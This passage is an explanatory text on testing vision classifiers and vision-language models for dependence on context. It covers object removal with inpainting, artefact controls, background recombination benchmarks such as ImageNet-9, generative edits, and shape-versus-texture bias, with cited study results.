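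Inserting an object leaves no hole to fill, but it creates abrupt edges and improbable scenes, which the researchers name as possible causes of the errors. Improbable combinations cannot be the only cause, because the detector made similar errors when the researchers pasted a second copy of an object into the photograph it came from. Another possible cause is that detectors combine information from a whole rectangle around each object. One detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra", and blanking out everything outside the cat's box did not correct the label. When the researchers also blanked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

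### When the model reacts to the edit

If removing an object changes a model's answer, that is evidence that the model relied on the object only if the model did not react to traces of the edit. The simplest edit, painting over the object in grey or black, leaves the most obvious traces. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that a ResNet is more likely to answer "maze" or "crossword" when small squares of an image are missing. They blacked out more and more squares of ImageNet photographs and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over all amounts of masking. The average was 34% when they started with the squares most important for recognising the object and 18% when they chose squares at random. If masking only removed information, accuracy should have been lower when the most important squares were removed first.

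The shape of a mask can also reveal the object it covers. A black mask in the shape of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses, so if the classifier keeps its answer, the tester may overestimate how much it relies on the surrounding face. The mask's colour can lead the tester to underestimate how much the surroundings contribute. With black masks, ResNet-50 often labelled the prairie grouse, a brown bird, as a black grouse.

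Balasubramanian and Feizi's remedy, layer masking, excludes the removed area from the calculation at each stage of the network. With this method, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy with up to half of the squares missing. Layer masking needs access to the network's internal calculations, so testers cannot use it on a commercial model available only through its maker's service.

Inpainting avoids leaving an unnatural hole but can introduce new errors. As Balasubramanian and Feizi point out, a generator filling in a dog's missing snout may well paint another snout. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026) compares captions of pictures before and after their centres were masked and filled in by versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. "A man in a blue shirt" became "a woman in a blue shirt", and a blue and white plane became "a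 blue truck with a tail". For ordinary photographs, closer reconstructions generally went with better captions, and masks with hard edges did more damage than blurred ones.

Some of the new captions may describe the new pictures correctly. If the generator painted a woman into the picture, a caption that mentions her is correct, so a tester has to check the finished image before counting the caption as an error. Such generation errors are probably more common in this experiment than in a careful removal test, because the masks often cut through the main subject of the photograph.

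### Artefact controls

An artefact control is a comparison edit that leaves similar traces but does not remove the object of interest. Shetty and colleagues made one by flipping each mask from left to right and inpainting the area under the flipped mask. In the examples they show, this hardly changed the segmentation, while removing the car or sign changed it considerably. They give no overall rate for the control, but across all categories, most removals affected only a few specific other categories, such as road and sidewalk after the removal of a car. If inpainting itself had caused these changes, they should have been spread more evenly across categories.

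In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) study how vision-language models read text in images. They erased the text from photographs by inpainting and recorded how the model's internal values differed between the original and edited versions. They calculated the main directions of change from these differences, then removed those directions from the model's internal values while it answered questions about unedited images. If the directions carry information about text, the model should lose its ability to read.

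They repeated the procedure with three ways of filling the gaps. As a control, they inpainted random text-free boxes that matched the text boxes in number, size and proportions. The figures below are for Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Edit used to find the directions | Variation explained by the first direction (%) | Change in text-reading accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Text removed, LaMa fill | 72.9 | −69.6 |
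| Text removed, Stable Diffusion XL fill | 71.2 | −67.8 |
| Text blurred | 68.4 | −64.2 |
| Random boxes without text | 12.3 | −0.1 |

The drop of 69.6 points comes from interfering with the model's internal values, not from erasing the text it had to read. The comparison between the rows is the relevant result for removal tests. The three fills gave similar results, so the effect is unlikely to depend on one inpainting method, and the random boxes show that inpainting alone does not produce it.

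A removal test can use the same design. Suppose a model changes 8% of its answers after irrelevant objects are removed and 3% after control edits of the same size and shape on empty background. About 5 percentage points can then be attributed to the missing objects. If the model's answers vary between identical requests, the tester also needs to measure how often they change with no edit. If that rate is 2%, only 1 of the control's 3 percentage points would come from traces left by the editing. Edits of the same size can still leave traces of different strength, because a patch of sky is easier to fill than the space behind a person.

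A tester can also do the reverse and remove the object that the model is supposed to recognise. In the beach photograph, the tester would erase the surfboard and leave the person. If the model still answers "surfboard", it may be relying on the rest of the scene. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) used this test in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* to find images on which a model's answer depended on the object itself. They kept an image only if the model named the object in the original but not after its removal. Of 6,403 labelled objects, 2,248 passed this check for all three of their models. The rest include objects that a model missed in the original, so not all of them show a model relying on context.

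### Which objects matter to people and to models

For many questions, it is hard to say in advance which objects are relevant. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, used people's reactions as the standard instead of a fixed rule. They removed three to six objects, one at a time, from each of 307 photographs of complex scenes, producing 1,306 edited versions. One model listed the objects, a second made the masks, and the image generator Nano Banana 2 filled the gaps. Fourteen people checked that the objects were gone.

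The researchers then asked people and 19 vision-language models to guess in one sentence what was happening in each picture, and to leave out objects that did not help explain the scene. The 227 people wrote 16,603 usable descriptions, and nobody saw two versions of the same scene. Each model described every image five times.

To measure how much an object matters, Wen and colleagues turned each description into an embedding that represents its meaning. The similarity of two descriptions is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Let $\bar{s}_o$ be the average similarity over all pairs of one description of the original image and one of the version without object $o$. For a model, five descriptions of each version give 25 pairs. The importance of the object is

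$$\text{CSS}(o) = 1 - \bar{s}_o$$

An object's counterfactual semantic saliency (CSS) score is close to 0 if removing the object barely changes the descriptions. The object with the highest score is the most important one in the scene.

The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, picked the same most important object as people in 57% to 65% of scenes. Two separate groups of people agreed with each other in 73%, and choosing at random would give about 25%. Newer models have since overtaken the two named here.

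The models' descriptions depended more than people's did on objects that were large, central or visually striking, and less on whether a person was present. One scene contains a fishing rod and a white bird that takes up more of the picture. Removing the rod changed people's descriptions the most, with fishing equipment becoming "a bunch of trash", but the rod was not the most important object for any of the 19 models. Models that were more overly sensitive to size tended to agree less with people (a correlation of −0.61). The correlations for the other three characteristics were weaker and not statistically significant. This is modest evidence that sensitivity to size causes the disagreement, because there were only 19 models and many came from the same few families.

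Nano Banana 2 sometimes changes more than the masked area. When it removed a television, for example, it also removed the pink light that the television's surround cast on the wall. Wen and colleagues therefore regenerated all 1,306 edited images with MAT, an older inpainting model that works differently. The gap between models and people remained, and so did the differences in what they were sensitive to. The researchers also measured changes outside the masks, which related to people's and models' descriptions in much the same way. Only one model differed significantly from people, and it was less sensitive to these changes. Editing traces are therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

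A model's description can differ from a human's without being wrong, since a scene has many acceptable descriptions. Wen and colleagues also leave open two explanations for the low sensitivity to people. A model may seldom mention people even when they are present, or it may keep mentioning them after they are removed, and only the latter would be a clear mistake.

### When context is legitimate evidence

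People use context too. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos note that people can recognise objects out of context but need more time. A model that ignored context would do worse on small and blurred objects, so a tester cannot treat every changed answer as a fault.

A simple calculation shows when context should matter. Suppose a long, flat object is either a surfboard or an ironing board, and that the two are equally likely before anyone looks at the picture. If the object's appearance and its surroundings provide independent evidence, then

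$$\text{odds of a surfboard} = \text{evidence from the object} \times \text{evidence from the context}$$

where each kind of evidence is the probability of what the picture shows if the object is a surfboard, divided by the probability if it is an ironing board. Let a person in a wetsuit be 20 times as likely beside a surfboard. The other numbers are also invented.

| Object in the picture | Evidence from the object | Odds with the person | Odds without the person |
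|---|---|---|---|
| Clear surfboard | 10,000 to 1 | 200,000 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |
| Blurred board | 1 to 2 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Clear ironing board | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 500 | 1 to 10,000 |

Removing the person should change the answer only for the blurred board. If a model also changes its answer for the clear surfboard, it gives the context too much weight or the object too little. A tester can distinguish these cases by showing people only the edited image and asking them the same question. If people can still answer confidently, a model that switches to a wrong answer has made an error. Otherwise, the removed object was useful evidence, and the case does not belong in a test of irrelevant objects.

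Shetty and colleagues draw a similar distinction between harmless and objectionable uses of context. In half of the relevant images, removing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot, and the model often relabelled the pot as a trash can. They consider this harmless because an empty pot looks like a trash can. But they object to the model using cars to tell roads from sidewalks, since roads without cars are common and a self-driving car has to recognise them.

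One method in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes an object from a photograph and then asks the model whether the object is there. A "yes" is an error, even if the object usually appears in such scenes, unless the edit has left part of it behind. According to the paper, imperfect edits can add noise to the results.

How much a model should rely on context also depends on where it will be used. The factor of 20 in the example might be right for holiday photographs but wrong for a surf shop, where boards stand along the wall and nobody wears a wetsuit. If a beach camera reports what people are carrying, some reliance on people may do little harm, because every carried board comes with a person. That reliance would be a serious fault if the camera had to find boards left on the sand.

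## Testing by changing backgrounds and object appearance

Even with the person erased from the surfboard photograph, the classifier may be relying on the sand, sea and sky. To find out, a tester can keep the surfboard and replace everything around it. The tester can also keep the setting and change the board's surface, or blacken the board, leaving only its outline. "Surfboard" is still the correct answer in each case, as long as people can recognise the board.

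### Cutting photographs apart and recombining them

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built ImageNet-9 by grouping part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle, insect and fish, with 450 test images in each. Every image had a single annotated rectangle around its object, and a program called GrabCut traced the object's outline within that rectangle. The researchers checked the test images by hand and discarded those with very bad outlines or a lot of background still attached to the object.

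They made several versions of each picture from these parts:

- Only-BG-T: covers the object's whole rectangle with a repeated strip of the surrounding background
- Only-FG: shows the object on black
- Mixed-Same: puts the object on a background from another picture of the same class
- Mixed-Rand: puts the object on a background from a random class
- Mixed-Next: puts every object of one class on backgrounds from one particular other class

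They avoided using inpainting to cover the objects because the network might put the same kind of object back into the picture, for example by filling a hole in a flower with an insect.

The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on ImageNet's pictures of the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet (%) | Trained on the nine classes (%) |
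|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Background alone (Only-BG-T) | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| New background, same class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| New background, random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| **Background gap** | 6.0 | 14.3 |

The background gap is the difference between the two rows above it. It measures the accuracy lost by changing what the background suggests about the class. Comparing images with random backgrounds directly to the original photographs would exaggerate this loss. The ImageNet network's accuracy falls by 19.9 points between those two sets, but it falls by 13.9 points even on Mixed-Same, where the new background comes from the correct class. Rough edges and leftover traces of the old background probably explain much of that 13.9-point drop, so Mixed-Same serves as a control for these artefacts.

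The gap across all the networks tested was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference between the two ranges. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, more training images hardly reduced it, and adversarial training did not help.

### What the background contributes

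Xiao and colleagues trained networks on backgrounds alone, and these networks classified roughly 40% to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore contain a lot of information about the class, but the result does not show that an ordinary classifier uses that information.

The 17.8% in the table is more direct but weak evidence. The covered rectangle still shows how large the object was, and some classes usually appear larger than others. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only pictures, apparently by using the rectangle's size. The 43.6% for the other ResNet-50 is probably too high for size alone to explain.

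Among the ImageNet-trained networks, the more accurate ones were better at guessing the class from a background alone, and also less easily misled by a background. The least accurate network (67.9% on ImageNet) scored 15.7% on backgrounds alone and had a gap of 13.6 points, while the most accurate (80.0%) scored 20.6% and had a gap of 7.8 points. Both findings can hold because a classifier can use the background when nothing else is visible and still rely mainly on the object when it is there. The paper's abstract states that more accurate models depend less on backgrounds, which describes only the smaller gap.

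Xiao and colleagues also report that a network trained on ImageNet-9 needed the background for about 35% of the test images, meaning that it classified them correctly in the original but wrongly with a random background. This figure is probably too high, because some failures may come from the cutting and pasting, and others from a new background that misleads the network.

They then searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class. As with the search over rotations, this figure depends on how many backgrounds the search can try, but some backgrounds caused far more errors than others. The most effective one, from a picture of an insect, made a ResNet-50 classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

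Training on Mixed-Rand pictures, whose backgrounds give no information about the class, reduced this dependence. Accuracy rose by 17.3 points on Mixed-Rand and by 22.3 points on Mixed-Next. It fell somewhat on the original photographs, as expected when a network stops using a cue that is usually correct.

### Scoring the object and the background separately

Once objects and backgrounds are separate, a tester can vary either one and hold the other fixed. This gives two scores:

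$$\text{background invariance} = P\big(f(o, b) = f(o, b')\big)$$

$$\text{object relevance} = P\big(f(o, b) \neq f(o', b)\big)$$

where $f(o,b)$ is the classifier's answer for object $o$ on background $b$, $b'$ is a different background, and $o'$ is an object of a different class. A good classifier scores close to 1 on both. A classifier that always answers "surfboard" scores 1 on background invariance and 0 on object relevance, while one that looks only at the background scores 0 on object relevance and usually low on background invariance. Like agreement scores, neither measures correctness, so the tester still has to report accuracy.

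It also helps to record which wrong answers the classifier gives. Suppose two classifiers each name the object correctly in 70% of the recombined pictures. If the first names the background's class in 25% and the second in 3%, the background is misleading the first, while the second's errors probably have another cause, such as the pasted edges.

### Measuring how badly a background fits

ImageNet-9 has only matching and mismatched backgrounds, although a surfboard is less out of place on a lake than in a kitchen. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) built ImageNet-OOC1k, a benchmark that grades the mismatch. They used existing masks to cut objects of 918 ImageNet classes out of photographs, and human-supervised inpainting to make 1,137 empty backgrounds. The objects and backgrounds can be combined in about 14 million ways.

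Their measure of distance comes from the last layer of a classifier, which holds a list of weights $u_i$ for each class $i$. The classifier scores a class by multiplying the image's features by these weights and adding up the results, so two classes with similar weights respond to similar features. The distance between classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|_2\,\|u_j\|_2}$$

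which is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. Each background takes the class of the object that used to be in it. For a background from a picture of a hen, the nearest classes are other birds, and the researchers pasted in objects from near, middling and distant classes.

All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance grew. Top-1 accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the nearest and the most distant objects. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for each object's size and position and, in a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, for how abrupt its edges were. CLIP showed the same decline, so training on text had not removed the dependence on context.

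Although accuracy fell on average as the mismatch grew, it rose on some backgrounds. These increases were more common with human environments, while most of the loss in accuracy came from nature scenes. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations. A tester who used only indoor backgrounds might therefore conclude that context hardly matters.

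The test may also be circular, because the researchers used classifiers to build the scale and then tested classifiers with it. To check, they built other scales. Distances based on DINO v2 and two other networks trained without labels gave the same decline. Distances based on CLIP's text embeddings or on WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings, gave differently shaped curves. The paper's "semantic distance" is therefore closer to visual similarity, as a network measures it, than to similarity of meaning.

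With only the background visible, six representative models named the missing object's exact class in 13.3% of scenes, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the correct one. Some of this success could come from hints left by the inpainting, a problem that Xiao and colleagues avoided by repeating strips of background.

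A network can detect an object and still give the wrong answer. Bersch and colleagues looked inside a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and decoded a class from each patch of the picture. In some failures, many patches gave the correct class but the final answer was wrong. Using these patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the method, so the gain on new pictures may be smaller. Most of the drop in accuracy with distance came from failures in which few patches gave the correct class.

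### Editing with a generative model

Cutting and pasting can't turn a sunny beach into an overcast one or give the surfboard a different pattern, but an image generator can. A test with a text-guided image editor might go as follows:

1. State one attribute and its new value, such as weather, from sunny to overcast.
2. Generate the edited picture, using a mask to protect the surfboard if the attribute concerns only the setting.
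3. Have people check that the weather has changed, that the board is still recognisable and that nothing else relevant is different.
4. Run the classifier on the original, on the edited picture, and on a control that the editor has regenerated without changing the weather.

The control serves the same purpose as in a removal test, since many editors slightly alter the whole picture, whatever the instruction. A tester could also apply the same edit to a whole concept, for example by putting snow under every vehicle in a test set, and then see which kinds of vehicle the classifier no longer recognises.

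In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) searched for any change in a generator's internal values that would make the classifier fail, rather than naming an attribute in advance. Their generator was BigGAN, a generative adversarial network. This kind of network learns to make pictures as it is trained against a second network, which learns to distinguish them from real ones.

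The search starts with a new picture of a chosen class, so its label is known without any annotation. The generator makes the picture in 18 steps, or layers. If $o_i$ is the output of layer $i$ and $g_i$ is that layer's calculation, the edited picture comes from

$$o_i = g_i(o_{i-1}) + p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the change added at that layer. The search begins with every $p_i$ at zero and follows the gradient until the classifier confidently gives a chosen wrong answer, while the total size of the changes stays below a limit. This resembles PGD, but the search adjusts the generator's values instead of the pixels. Early layers affect coarse features, such as an object's shape and position, and later ones affect materials, edges and colours. Dunn and colleagues changed only the first six layers, to get differences that people could describe.

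To check their test, the researchers deliberately built faults into classifiers. A faulty classifier might tell a castle from a palace by whether the sky is cloudy. Their test detected such faults, which existing tests missed. A search limited to changes of 4/255 per pixel value can't turn a clear sky into a cloudy one, so we would expect it to miss this fault. Planting a known fault is a useful check for any new test, because the tester knows what the test should find.

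In earlier experiments, the group found that leading classifiers were not robust to coarse or fine changes of this kind. Adversarial training on pixel changes made the classifiers even less robust to the coarse changes. The same training also did not improve robustness to rotations or background changes.

People judged that about 80% of the generated pictures still showed the original class. Dunn and colleagues consider this high enough for finding faults, which is reasonable, since someone can look through the failures and discard the invalid pictures. But it would be too low for measuring accuracy. If a classifier were right on 95% of the valid pictures and matched the original label on 10% of the invalid ones, its measured accuracy would be $0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 10 = 78\%$, and most of the apparent errors would come from invalid pictures.

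### Shape against texture

The best-known edits to an object's surface replace its texture with that of something else. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to make images such as a cat with elephant skin. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, people nearly always labeled the images by shape, while four classifiers tended to label them by texture.

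*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* describes a similar test of an older network, VGG-19, using 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object. The network's top answer was the correct shape for only five silhouettes, and the correct shape ranked 209th on average. VGG-19 relied more on shape for manufactured and rigid objects than for animals, so the choice of classes can affect the result considerably.

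The usual score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape} + \text{answers matching the texture}}$$

Shape bias counts only the answers that match the shape or the texture, and the answers it ignores can be a large share. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports that, when the pictures had no shading to show depth, five leading networks named the shape correctly in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. Their shape bias was therefore about 56%, but they named neither correctly in 38% of trials. People who were told to name the shape succeeded in 87%. The tasks differed because nobody can instruct an ordinary classifier to look for shape. Even so, 87% is higher than the networks' combined 62% for shape and texture.

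A conflict between two cues shows which one a network follows, but not how well it could manage with either alone. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), whose title contradicts the 2018 paper, is based on suppressing one cue at a time:

| Cue to suppress | Edit |
|---|---|
| Overall shape | Cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffle the pieces |
| Local shape | Rotate each piece of an 8 by 8 grid |
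| Texture | Smooth the surfaces but keep the edges, or blur the whole picture |
| Colour | Convert to grey, or shuffle the colour channels |

A network that loses little accuracy after one of these edits did not need much of what the edit removed. But none of the edits changes only one cue. Shuffling a picture creates new edges between the pieces, and blurring softens outlines as well as texture. The strength of each edit also matters, because comparing a heavy blur with a mild shuffle would make almost any network look dependent on texture.

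*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) keeps the local detail and changes only the arrangement, using pairs of pictures in which the same pieces form different objects. A control network that processes only small regions did no better than chance, so the seams between the pieces evidently didn't reveal which object was shown. Models that did well on the anagrams also tended to do better on other tests, including robustness to noise. The paper recommends training networks to combine local texture with overall shape instead of favouring one.

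Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, calls the literature on texture bias split and unresolved, and attributes much of the conflict to differences in method. But he argues that the bias is built into the design of convolutional networks, so more data or augmentation won't remove it.

A large comparison from September 2026 supports the narrower claim that networks are worse than people at using overall shape. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports on the study, which Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and others published in *iScience*. They compared people with more than 200 networks with many different designs and training methods, using 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions of the pictures were solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur with no visible outline. Still others were filled with many small copies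 of an object, which kept the inner detail but removed the normal outline.

No network fully reproduced the human pattern of results across these conditions, and the networks were consistently worse than people when only the silhouette was left. This doesn't prove that networks ignore shape in ordinary photographs, because solid silhouettes are rare in most training sets and a network may fail on them simply because they are unfamiliar. For some uses, the failure matters whatever its cause. The beach camera, for example, has to recognise a surfboard even when the surfer carrying it is nearly a silhouette against a low sun.

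### Costs and faults compared with pixel-level tests

Adding noise takes a line of code and almost no checking. Recombining pictures requires a mask for every object and a clean version of every background, but after that new combinations take very little work. Generated edits need the most checking, because each one can go wrong in a different way. If three people each spend ten seconds on every picture in a set of 10,000, the checking takes about 83 hours in total.

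An edit can also change more than the attribute the tester named. For example, an edit meant to make the sky overcast may also dim the surfboard, remove its shadow or replace the person with somebody else. Adding noise has no such side effects, because a formula specifies exactly what happens to each pixel. Testers can catch some unintended changes by comparing the pixels outside the edited area with the original, but this doesn't work for changes of weather or lighting, which should affect the whole scene.

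Using another model to reject bad edits can save labour, but it can also hide the errors that the test is meant to find. Suppose 1,000 edited pictures are all valid and the classifier gets 200 wrong. If a filter that resembles the classifier rejects 250 pictures, including 150 of those 200, the measured error rate is 50 in 750, or 6.7%, instead of 20%. A filter trained on different data may share fewer of the classifier's mistakes, but people still need to check a sample of the rejected pictures.

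Freely recombining objects and backgrounds also produces scenes that rarely occur. If 1% of a camera's pictures have a strongly mismatched background, a 15-point drop in accuracy on those pictures lowers overall accuracy by 0.15 points. The drop may still matter if the rare scenes are the dangerous ones, such as an animal on a motorway. For the beach camera, a car park and the roof of a van are more useful test backgrounds than a kitchen.

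Severity is harder to define for these changes than for noise or blur. The limit that Dunn and colleagues set applies to the internal values of one generator, so the same number would represent a different severity in another. The distance used by Bersch and colleagues comes closer to a general scale, but it grades only the mismatch between object and background, and the choice of distance measure changes the shape of the curve. There is no comparable scale for how overcast a beach is or how unusual a surfboard's pattern looks. Without one, two laboratories that both report accuracy "under changed weather" may have run tests of very different difficulty, and they would have to exchange the pictures to compare their results.
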